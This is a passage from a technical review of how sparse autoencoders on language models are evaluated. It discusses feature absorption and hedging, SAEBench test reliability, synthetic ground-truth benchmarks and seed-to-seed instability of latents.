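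Chanin and colleagues used ablation to test whether the model uses that contribution. They inserted the SAE into the model, adding back its reconstruction error so that the insertion itself changed nothing, and then zeroed one latent at a time. They measured the model's output score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed only the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction and repeated the check, the large effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the model gets the S in "short" from a latent that anyone browsing the dictionary would label "short".

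The same study also tried to make the model name a different first letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs, at layers 7–9, this worked well on average, but some tokens changed completely and others didn't change at all. Absorption would produce such a split, because zeroing latent 6510 does nothing to a token on which it was already off, but the experiment doesn't establish that absorption was the cause.

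### Counting absorption

Some gaps in a latent's coverage are harmless. In an SAE from layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". Each misses many L tokens, but a reader can find both latents and see that they divide the tokens by case. Chanin and colleagues call this feature splitting and wanted to distinguish it from absorption.

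K-sparse probing is used to detect when the feature for a letter has split across several latents. If a probe on k + 1 latents has an F1 more than 0.03 above that of a probe on k latents, the extra latent is treated as part of a split and added to the main latents for that letter. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 would have worked about as well.

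The next step is to find tokens where the probe is right but every main latent is off. A token counts as absorbed if the largest ablation effect of any latent exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0, and the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. For each letter, the absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

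On this measure, absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, with no obvious pattern by layer. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction between them.

### SAEBench's version of the test

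Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation check. It works only in layers where the information about the first letter is still at the word's token, and in Gemma 2 2B the attention heads copy that information to the end of the prompt at around layer 18 of 26. After that, zeroing a latent at the word has little effect on the answer, even if the latent has absorbed the letter. The check is also slow, and it needs a task the model can answer with a single token, which would rule out many other hierarchies.

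SAEBench's version asks instead how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. It takes every token in the vocabulary made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and trains a probe for each letter on 80% of them. It selects the main latents with the same 0.03 rule, considering up to ten per letter. For each remaining token, it computes three quantities along the probe's direction:

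- P, the projection of the model's own activation;
- M, the total contribution of the main latents, where each contributes its strength times the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe;
- A, the total contribution of the other latents that point the same way as the probe.

A token counts as a case of absorption if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies its first letter correctly. If the probe can't find the letter, a latent shouldn't lose marks for missing it.
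2. M is less than P, so the main latents don't account for the whole feature.
3. A is at least a minimum share of P, so other latents make up some of the shortfall.

The score for that token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and for every other token it is 0. Suppose that P is 10, the main latent for S contributes 2 and other latents contribute 6. The score is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The missing 2 is reconstruction error or the work of latents that point the other way, and the score ignores it. If five tokens out of 100 are like this and the other 95 score 0, the average is 5 × 0.75 / 100 = 0.0375. SAEBench subtracts this from 1 so that higher is better, and reports 0.9625.

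In practice the other 95 tokens would rarely score 0, because the default settings exclude almost nothing. The minimum share in the third condition is 0, and the number of absorbing latents can be as large as the dictionary. The minimum cosine similarity with the probe is −1, which excludes no latents beyond those already excluded by the rule that a latent's contribution must be positive. Suppose that on each of the 95 ordinary tokens the main latent contributes 9 and several unrelated latents together contribute 0.5. Each token then scores 0.5 / 9.5, or about 0.05, and the average rises from 0.0375 to about 0.0875. More than half of the measured absorption would come from small overlaps that no reader of the dictionary would call absorption.

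The second condition also creates a jump in the score. Suppose the main latents contribute 9.9 out of 10, others contribute 3, and latents pointing the other way cancel the excess. The token then scores 0.23, but if the main latents contributed 10.1, it would score 0. This probably matters little when averaged over thousands of tokens, but it makes the score for a single token hard to interpret.

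*AdaptiveK* (2025), which tests an SAE design that varies the number of active latents, reports a stricter figure, the full absorption rate, alongside the average. This is the share of tokens where the main latents are inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, supplies nearly all of the letter's direction. For an SAE on Mistral-7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an average of 66.1% but a full rate of 17.0%. Some of the gap must be partial absorption, which the average is meant to include, and some is probably incidental overlap. The full rate is the better measure of how often a latent misses a case completely.

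Both figures depend on the SAE having a latent for the letter. If it has none, the test still picks the best available latent as the main one, even though it represents the letter poorly, and most of the letter's direction then counts as absorbed. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE built around hierarchies, accepts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. Such a rule would matter more for rare medical terms than for letters, because the SAE is more likely to lack latents for those terms.

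The score also covers only tokens that start with the letter, so false positives don't affect it. This matters when interpreting the finding that absorption falls as L0 rises. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats two-letter prefixes such as "st" as children of the letter and follows the latents across sparsity levels. At one level, absorption affects 35% of a letter's tokens. At an L0 of 640, a letter's main latent fires on at least half the tokens for each of 8.9 letters on average. Such a latent rarely misses a word starting with S, but it's useless for telling S from T. Absorption scores are therefore hard to interpret without the L0 and the precision of the main latents.

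Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench leaves out the absorption test, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. So the audit doesn't report how much the absorption score changes across reruns with different random seeds.

### Hierarchies other than spelling

First letters make an odd hierarchy because the parent is a fact about spelling, the children are words with unrelated meanings, and the parent is of little use to a model in most text. Absorption might be rarer, or more common, where the parent is a category the model uses constantly.

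The best evidence on absorption beyond spelling comes from *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, which extends the first-letter test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. It uses tokens as they occur in the Pile rather than isolated vocabulary items. The SAEs decompose layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, and the figures are averages over three training runs. Mean family absorption in ordinary SAEs was between 46% and 55%. The BatchTopK design had 25.3% absorption on the first-letter test and 55.2% on the families. The two tests use different texts and labels, so the twofold difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that spelling tests can understate absorption for categories of meaning.

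The ranking of designs also changed. Matryoshka SAEs absorbed least of the ordinary designs on the families, but BatchTopK SAEs had the lowest full absorption on first letters. Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs clearly ahead on first letters in Gemma 2 2B. A design that does best on first letters in one model may therefore not do best on another hierarchy, or on first letters in another model.

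The paper's own design, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of six that switch on together. Its mean absorption was 23.9% on the families and 11.3% on first letters. The family test gives SASA some advantage because it scores a whole group as one unit but scores ordinary latents one at a time. SASA also did better on the first-letter test, which scores single latents for every design, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole difference. However, SASA's reconstruction was slightly worse, and its automated interpretability score was lower, at 83.2% against 86–88% for the other designs.

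SASA also raises doubt about whether the family test measures only absorption. In Mistral-7B, the months form a circle inside one of SASA's groups. If a model represents months by position on a circle, no single direction stands for "month", and an ordinary SAE has to cover the circle with several latents. The test would count this as absorption even though no sparsity penalty has switched off an otherwise good "month" latent. Distinguishing the two explanations requires inspecting the latents.

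Expert-maintained classifications can supply labels too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) scores single latents against labels at more than one level of a hierarchy, using letters and two-letter prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomy of living organisms. The city labels come from GeoNames, a public database, and cover 87 countries and six continents. The experiment puts each city's name into a question about its country or continent to elicit this information. Without such a question, a model processing a text about Lyon may not represent Europe, so a "Europe" latent that stays off there is not necessarily faulty. Spelling largely avoids this problem. The first of SAEBench's three conditions deals with it if someone trains a probe for the parent and discards the tokens on which the probe fails. A hierarchy of diseases would need the same safeguard.

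### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse with width, but narrower SAEs can have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. If an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes some of one feature into the latent for the other.

The cause is the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. For example, an SAE might have a single latent and be trained on activations where a parent feature f₁ appears alone 30% of the time and with its child f₂ 10% of the time. A latent that points exactly along f₁ reconstructs the first kind of activation perfectly but misses f₂ in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the latent to about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂ makes reconstruction slightly worse on the first kind and much better on the second, which lowers the average error to about 0.07. Training therefore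 favours the tilted latent, though it no longer represents either feature. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the latent fires on the same activations either way.

The two faults leave different traces:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or a limit on active latents | Reconstruction error |
| Features involved | Usually parent and child, both with their own latents | Any correlated pair, only one with its own latent |
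| What goes wrong | The parent's latent stays off when the child is present | The latent's direction contains part of another feature |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected alike |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

If two features tend to exclude each other, hedging mixes a negative amount of one into the latent for the other. A latent for one diagnosis might then partly encode the absence of another that doctors rarely record with it. This would be hard to see in a list of the passages where the latent fires most strongly.

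Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tested for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further. They also trained an unexpanded copy on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, the further training should remove those parts. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, minus the shift expected along random directions. Hedging was severe at widths of 4,096 and below and decreased as width increased, but it was still present at 65,536 latents. SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so hedging is probably present in every public SAE.

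This makes the good absorption scores of Matryoshka SAEs harder to interpret. Their inner levels are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they reduce absorption but increase hedging, and SAEBench has a separate test only for absorption. Adjusting the weight on each level improves the balance, but both problems remain.

### What passage averages hide

Absorption is easy to miss in a test that averages over passages. Suppose a 128-token passage contains ten words that start with S, and a latent fires at strength 2 on each. Its average is 20 / 128, or 0.156. If the latent doesn't fire on "short", the average is 18 / 128, or 0.141, and ordinary variation between passages would hide the difference. The failure would show up only in passages where "short" is the only word that starts with S.

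Averaging also discards the position. Consider the sentence "The doctor prescribed warfarin because her clot was getting worse", and treat each of its ten words as one token. The concept is the name of a drug, and the only token with that label is "warfarin". Three imaginary latents all get the same passage average:

| Where the latent fires | Passage average | Precision on drug names | Recall on drug names |
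|---|---|---|---|
| At 10 on "warfarin" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At 10 on "prescribed" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| At 1 on every word | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A k-sparse probe receives only each latent's average activation over a passage. With enough varied passages, it could rule out a latent that fires on every word of every text. It would have more trouble ruling out the latent for "prescribed", because that word appears mostly near drug names. It would also have more trouble with a latent that fires throughout clinical writing if the passages without drug names come from news articles. Token-level labels distinguish all three from a latent for drug names.

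Token-level tests, however, depend on the relevant information being at the token they test. RAVEL edits an entity at the last token of its name. When a name spans several tokens, this assumes that the model has gathered its information about the entity at the last one. The first-letter task avoids this problem by using only single-token words. Information can also move to a later position in the prompt, as the layer-18 limit in Gemma 2 2B illustrates. A feature like "this patient probably has an infection" may not belong to any particular word, so an average or maximum over the passage may be a better measure of it.

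### Fuzzing

Automated interpretability also has a token-level test, called fuzzing. The judge sees passages with marked tokens and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The marks are correct in some passages and wrong in others. In detection, by contrast, the judge assesses each passage as a whole.

A latent might fire on the dose after the name of a heart drug, such as the "5" in "warfarin 5 mg", but be described as "text about heart medicine". This description would do well on detection because the passages where the latent fires are about heart medicine. It would do badly on fuzzing, since the judge couldn't tell from it that a mark on "5" is right and one on "daily" is wrong.

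A description can also score high on fuzzing but lower on detection. Suppose a latent fires on "of" only within the names of diseases, and its description is "the word 'of'". This helps the judge accept correct marks and reject marks on other words in fuzzing, but it fails on detection because almost every passage contains the word. Paulo and colleagues note that this can happen when a description captures the token but not the context, especially for common tokens, and they recommend using both tests.

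Implementations differ in detail. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents in a structured language instead of free text, uses 50 passages in which the latent fires and 50 random ones, each 32 tokens long. It draws the passages in which the latent fires from ten bands of activation strength, to include weak firings as well as strong ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports the score as an AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

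Fuzzing needs no labelled concepts, so anyone can run it on medical text as easily as on web pages, if the judge knows enough medicine to apply the description. But it starts from the places where a latent fires. Latent 6510 with the description "words that start with S" would score well, because the correct marks would all be on such words. Its failure to fire on "short" would lower the score only if one of the wrong marks fell on that word. A test can find such gaps only if it has labels for the tokens on which the latent should have fired, and in a specialised field an expert has to supply them.

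## How far can the scores be trusted?

Even with good labels, a score is useful only if a second run gives a similar number and better SAEs score higher. In May 2026, Chanin checked both conditions for SAEBench's general quality measures: k-sparse probing, a larger variant of it, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The audit leaves out absorption and also unlearning, which needs chat models.

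The larger variant, sae-probes, has 113 yes-or-no datasets, while the original draws on five. It is derived from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and SAEBench's maintainers added it after publishing the suite. It also tunes the probe more carefully, testing several strengths of the penalty that keeps the probe's weights small and choosing the one that works best on held-out examples.

### Noise in a repeated test

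Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and decomposes layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed of the evaluation changed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test. From this spread, Chanin derived the least reliable difference, which is how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the gap is significant at the 95% level:

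$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here s is the standard deviation over the five runs. The factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The factor t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. For k-sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Least reliable difference |
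|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
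| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents zeroed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP is the least reliable score. With 10 latents zeroed, its mean is 0.025 and its standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is larger than the mean score itself. RAVEL's score varies by only 0.001 between runs, but the two metrics it averages, cause and isolation, each vary by nearly 0.02, so they must move in opposite directions.

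Averaging several runs helps. With S runs per SAE, the formula becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

which gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (Chanin's text states 1.6s and 1.0s, which are too low for this formula.)

The choice of datasets can also distort a comparison between SAEs. On k-sparse probing with one latent, the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents averaged 0.756 over five runs, against 0.722 for the one with 65,000. Single runs could barely establish a gap of 0.034, but it is well above the smallest gap that averages of five can establish, about 0.013. Yet on the 113 datasets of sae-probes, both SAEs scored 0.763. The narrower SAE's advantage is repeatable, but it seems to come from the five datasets in the first test rather than from the SAE. Rerunning that test with new seeds can't reveal this error, which matters for anyone who wants to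 extend the result to a concept the datasets don't cover.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 or 100 active latents) on 1.5 billion tokens and ran every test on 28 checkpoints of each. Most scores rose during training, but SCR and TPP often fell.

TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. It was nearly flat at 20 latents, the number Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results, and rose at 10 or fewer. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs at every setting from 2 latents to 500. At 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the steeper of the two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, a large drop for a score typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

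This argument assumes that more training makes an SAE better, but a fault like absorption could get worse while reconstruction improves. A score that falls with more training is therefore a reason to doubt the test, but it doesn't prove the test wrong.

A harder and more realistic task is to tell similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, with three training seeds per variant. The spread in each score can come from the variant, the training seed, and fluctuation between checkpoints. For k-sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. For sae-probes, the variant accounted for 27%. The variant's share exceeded 20%, the level Chanin counts as reliable evidence, for only 7 of the 34 scores: four basic statistics such as squared error, sae-probes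 with one or five latents, and RAVEL.

The best variant also depended on the test. The average correlation between rankings from different tests was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. When researchers train only one SAE per variant, the differences in scores on most of these tests are largely due to the training seed.

### A synthetic model with known features

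A test can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. To find out, one needs SAEs whose true quality is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, replace the language model with a program that generates activations from features they have chosen in advance. Each activation is

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where the dᵢ are 16,384 fixed directions in a space of 768 dimensions, cᵢ is the strength of feature i (zero if it is off), and b is a constant offset. About 34 features are active at a time. Some fire on 40% of activations and others on 0.05%. Most belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do under "animal". A weak pattern of correlations links the features further.

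The standard test trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations, so most features have no latent of their own. Two measures then compare the SAE with the truth:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. If an SAE had two latents, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to their partners, its MCC would be 0.75.
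- F1 compares firing. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best and combines precision and recall, as in the first-letter task.

An SAE can score well on either similarity or F1 and badly on the other. For example, a latent that points in the right direction but fires too often has high similarity and low F1.

No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear probes trained on the same activations, with the true labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly pick the latent that best fits what is left of the activation, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their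 MCC and F1 fell, so they were exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

How much an SAE recovers depends heavily on the synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. When feature frequencies varied widely, three of the four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the number of features and the imbalance between common and rare ones across 16 settings. SAEs did well with few features of similar frequency and badly with many features of unequal frequency. Nobody knows which setting is closest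 to a real language model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to real models. The finding that SAEs recover rare features worst is more robust, and probably the most relevant to specialised fields.

### Scores against the truth

For the audit, Chanin built synthetic versions of k-sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and ran them on 35 SAEs of five designs. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so this method can't check them. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC, the true measure. A correlation of 1 means both rank the SAEs in the same order.

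| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At 500 latents, SCR gives higher scores to worse SAEs. It looks reasonable at 10 latents, but it still ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built this dictionary from the 4,096 most frequent true features, with exactly the right activations. One possible reason for the low ranking is that a perfect dictionary has a single latent for a simple false cue, so zeroing ten latents also removes information the probe needs. SCR's correlation with MCC also varied between 0.90 and −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features fired, though each figure is based on only five trained SAEs.

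Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. That weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench, since these are two of the five tests on which they did best. A third, absorption, hasn't been audited. However, the lead Matryoshka SAEs have in SynthSAEBench doesn't depend on any of these tests.

K-sparse probing is the best of the three, but it has weaknesses too. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy on single features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Its correlation with F1 at that setting was −0.22. A probe fits a separate threshold for each latent, so firing weakly on many wrong tokens barely lowers a latent's score. Those false alarms would matter to someone who wants to read a latent directly as a sign of a diagnosis.

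Chanin also tested probing on features outside the 4,096 most frequent, which the SAEs should mostly lack. Scores on these features should correlate only weakly with SAE quality, and in the main synthetic model they did. In two of three variants, however, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Chanin's explanation is that when the missing features fire often enough, a probe can detect them through correlated latents that the SAE does have. A good probing score for a concept therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has a latent for it.

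### Dictionaries with random parts

A simpler check is to run a test on a language model or SAE that can't have learned much. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a randomised copy of Pythia-1B. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the same conclusion more generally in its title. Another option is to keep the trained language model and randomise the SAE.

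Korznikov and colleagues did this in part. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, alongside three restricted versions:

- Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's directions stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and its decoder.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

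In the closest comparisons, restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, although full training should win easily if the tests measure learned features. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on k-sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The probing gap is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin requires between two single runs.

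Much of this depends on the soft-frozen version, which is only loosely "random". A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder is also free to learn, so such an SAE can represent a good deal. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse where the decoder matters. Explained variance for one design was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 for soft-frozen, and about 0.6 for the other two. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training.

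The result is most damaging for k-sparse probing. A frozen decoder scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225, the same as full training, and a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Karvonen and colleagues also got 0.65 from a single position of the raw activation vector, so on this test full training adds about 0.05 to what an arbitrary direction provides. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high scores to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a topic or a language by chance.

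Chanin ran two harsher controls on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. One shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other replaced all the weights with random ones and kept the same L0.

| SAE | k-sparse probing, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 5 | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
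| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The scores differ from those above because Chanin used a smaller version of each test. Shuffling made no difference to the probing or automated interpretability scores, because those tests depend only on when a latent fires, not on whether its direction corresponds to anything in the language model. With every weight random, all the scores dropped well beyond the noise, so the tests do detect a complete failure to learn. But 0.745 would look respectable to anyone who expected a useless SAE to score 0.5. Automated interpretability has a similarly high floor, because a judge can do well by always answering "no".

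Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and suggest that new designs should have to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin. The same check would be easy to add to a test in a specialised field. It is also more necessary there, because chance correlations are more likely to affect the scores when a test has few labelled examples.

### Ordinary probes do better

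A linear probe on the raw activations is the obvious alternative to an SAE for detecting a concept that somebody has already labelled. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the two. As Chanin summarises it, probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when training examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts. One might have expected a sparse, readable description to help in these conditions, which are common in medicine.

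The gap also appears with labels that are correct by construction. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each concept, they compared the single latent that correlated best with it to the output of a linear probe. The probes did better than every SAE design, usually by a wide margin, until two concepts had a correlation above 0.9 in the training data and the probes could no longer separate them.

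Mueller and colleagues also found that a classifier using all the latents together could recover the concepts almost perfectly, so the SAEs had kept the information but spread it across latents. Accuracy generally stopped improving at about 10 latents. Most latents responded to only one concept, but changing a concept's best latent often altered several other concepts in the model's output, so probing can't replace tests like RAVEL.

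SAEs may still be useful for finding unlabelled concepts, but a test on labelled concepts should report an ordinary probe's score alongside the SAE's. A k-sparse probe's score of 0.75 on a rare disease is disappointing if an ordinary probe scores 0.95, but good if the ordinary probe scores 0.76.

### Different seeds, different latents

A doctor or biologist usually cares about a particular latent, which may not appear again in a second training run. Researchers usually check this by training two SAEs that differ only in their random seed, and counting a latent as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of latents were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B.

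Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were less likely than others to have a match in another run. They measured a latent's importance by how much the language model's loss rises when that latent is zeroed. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. The pattern was similar in four other models.

They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that many language models produce at a few positions in the activation vector and on a few tokens, often the first. These values stretch the set of activations along one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, this direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

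An SAE can reconstruct one dominant direction in many ways. Suppose an activation is (6, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. One latent along (1, 0) at strength 6 reconstructs it, but so do two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 5, because their second components cancel. A TopK SAE's training objective doesn't favour the first solution as long as there are latents to spare, so different seeds produce different sets of partial latents. Zeroing the first of the pair leaves (3, −4), which has a large second component that the original activation lacked. The zeroed latent therefore looks very important, although much of the damage comes from the broken cancellation.

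A penalty on strengths favours the single latent, because 6 is less than 5 + 5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

The dominant direction also flatters reconstruction scores. If it holds a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

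$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the dominant direction}}{\text{reported unexplained share}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

An SAE on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction. The differences between diagnoses presumably lie outside that direction, where errors barely affect the total.

Most SAEBench results and nearly all of Chanin's audit rest on Gemma 2 2B, which is among the least affected models. Its dominant direction holds 78% of the variance, and 87% of its 50 most important latents recurred. Even so, the formula implies that the error outside the dominant direction is about 4.5 times the reported error. Results from GPT-2 or Pythia need more caution, particularly where researchers chose latents by zeroing them. Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards,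 which raised sharing among the top 50 latents to at least 73% in the affected models. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the most important latents but not of the rest.

### Agreement that probing doesn't register

Choi and colleagues address the wider problem by replacing the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes its latent strengths in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem for each activation to find the best sparse combination of the current directions before updating those directions. Over 36 configurations on two image models and two small language models, the average cosine similarity between matched directions in different runs was 0.84, 17.6% above the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% above the best of them. Agreement on when latents fire, measured as a correlation,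 was 0.78, 35.9% above the average and 13.3% above the best.

On the 113 tasks of sae-probes, this improvement is invisible. The scores below are AUCs.

| | Pythia-160M, k = 1 | Pythia-160M, k = 5 | GPT-2 small, k = 1 | GPT-2 small, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Best SAE design | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The probing test, the most reliable in the suite, evaluates only a few latents per task, so a dictionary can become much more reproducible without improving its probing score.

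It is harder to say whether reproducible latents are also more accurate. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, the agreement of directions between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the SAE recovered the true directions, which makes agreement a promising check when the true directions are unknown. But high agreement can also be misleading. On an image model, a version of ConSDL without the penalty on near-identical latents agreed better across seeds than the full method (0.85 against 0.78), even though 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates.

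## Why might generic tests miss specialised features?

In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (August 2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby argue that the standard tests use the wrong concepts, a separate problem from the noise and chance correlations that would affect a test on any subject. The paper argues for training SAEs on text from a single field, in their case medicine. In the discussion, they write that evaluation relies on "generic behavioural probes" and neglects whether individual features are meaningful in specific domains. Their example is SAEBench's absorption test, which uses features for "word starts with x" and which they therefore consider useless for evaluating absorption in a specialised field.

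The complaint takes up two sentences, and no experiment supports it. The paper's main results cover reconstruction and automated interpretability but not absorption, on either letters or diseases, so its suggestion that medical SAEs show less absorption is also untested.

O'Neill and colleagues credit the wider point to a review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The review makes related points: an SAE may lack the concepts a user needs, a latent's apparent meaning can shift with the dataset, and a probe finds only concepts that somebody already thought to look for. But its discussion of SAEs, probes and benchmarks doesn't contrast generic probes with specific fields or mention SAEBench, so the specific criticism of SAEBench seems to be O'Neill and colleagues' own. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest that an SAE may lack concepts because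 its training data was too narrow, which is in tension with a proposal to train on medicine alone.

Several details of generic tests could cause them to miss a specialised latent. Some of these details matter more than others, and some are easy to fix.

### How much of the dictionary the labels reach

Most of the concept-based tests can use several latents per concept, but the number of latents they reach is still small:

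| Test | Concepts | Latents per concept, at most | Latents in total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, k = 5 | 35 tasks | 5 | 175 |
| Absorption (main latents) | 26 letters | 10 | 260 |
| TPP | 10 classes | 20 | 200 |
| SCR | 8 pairs | 20 | 160 |

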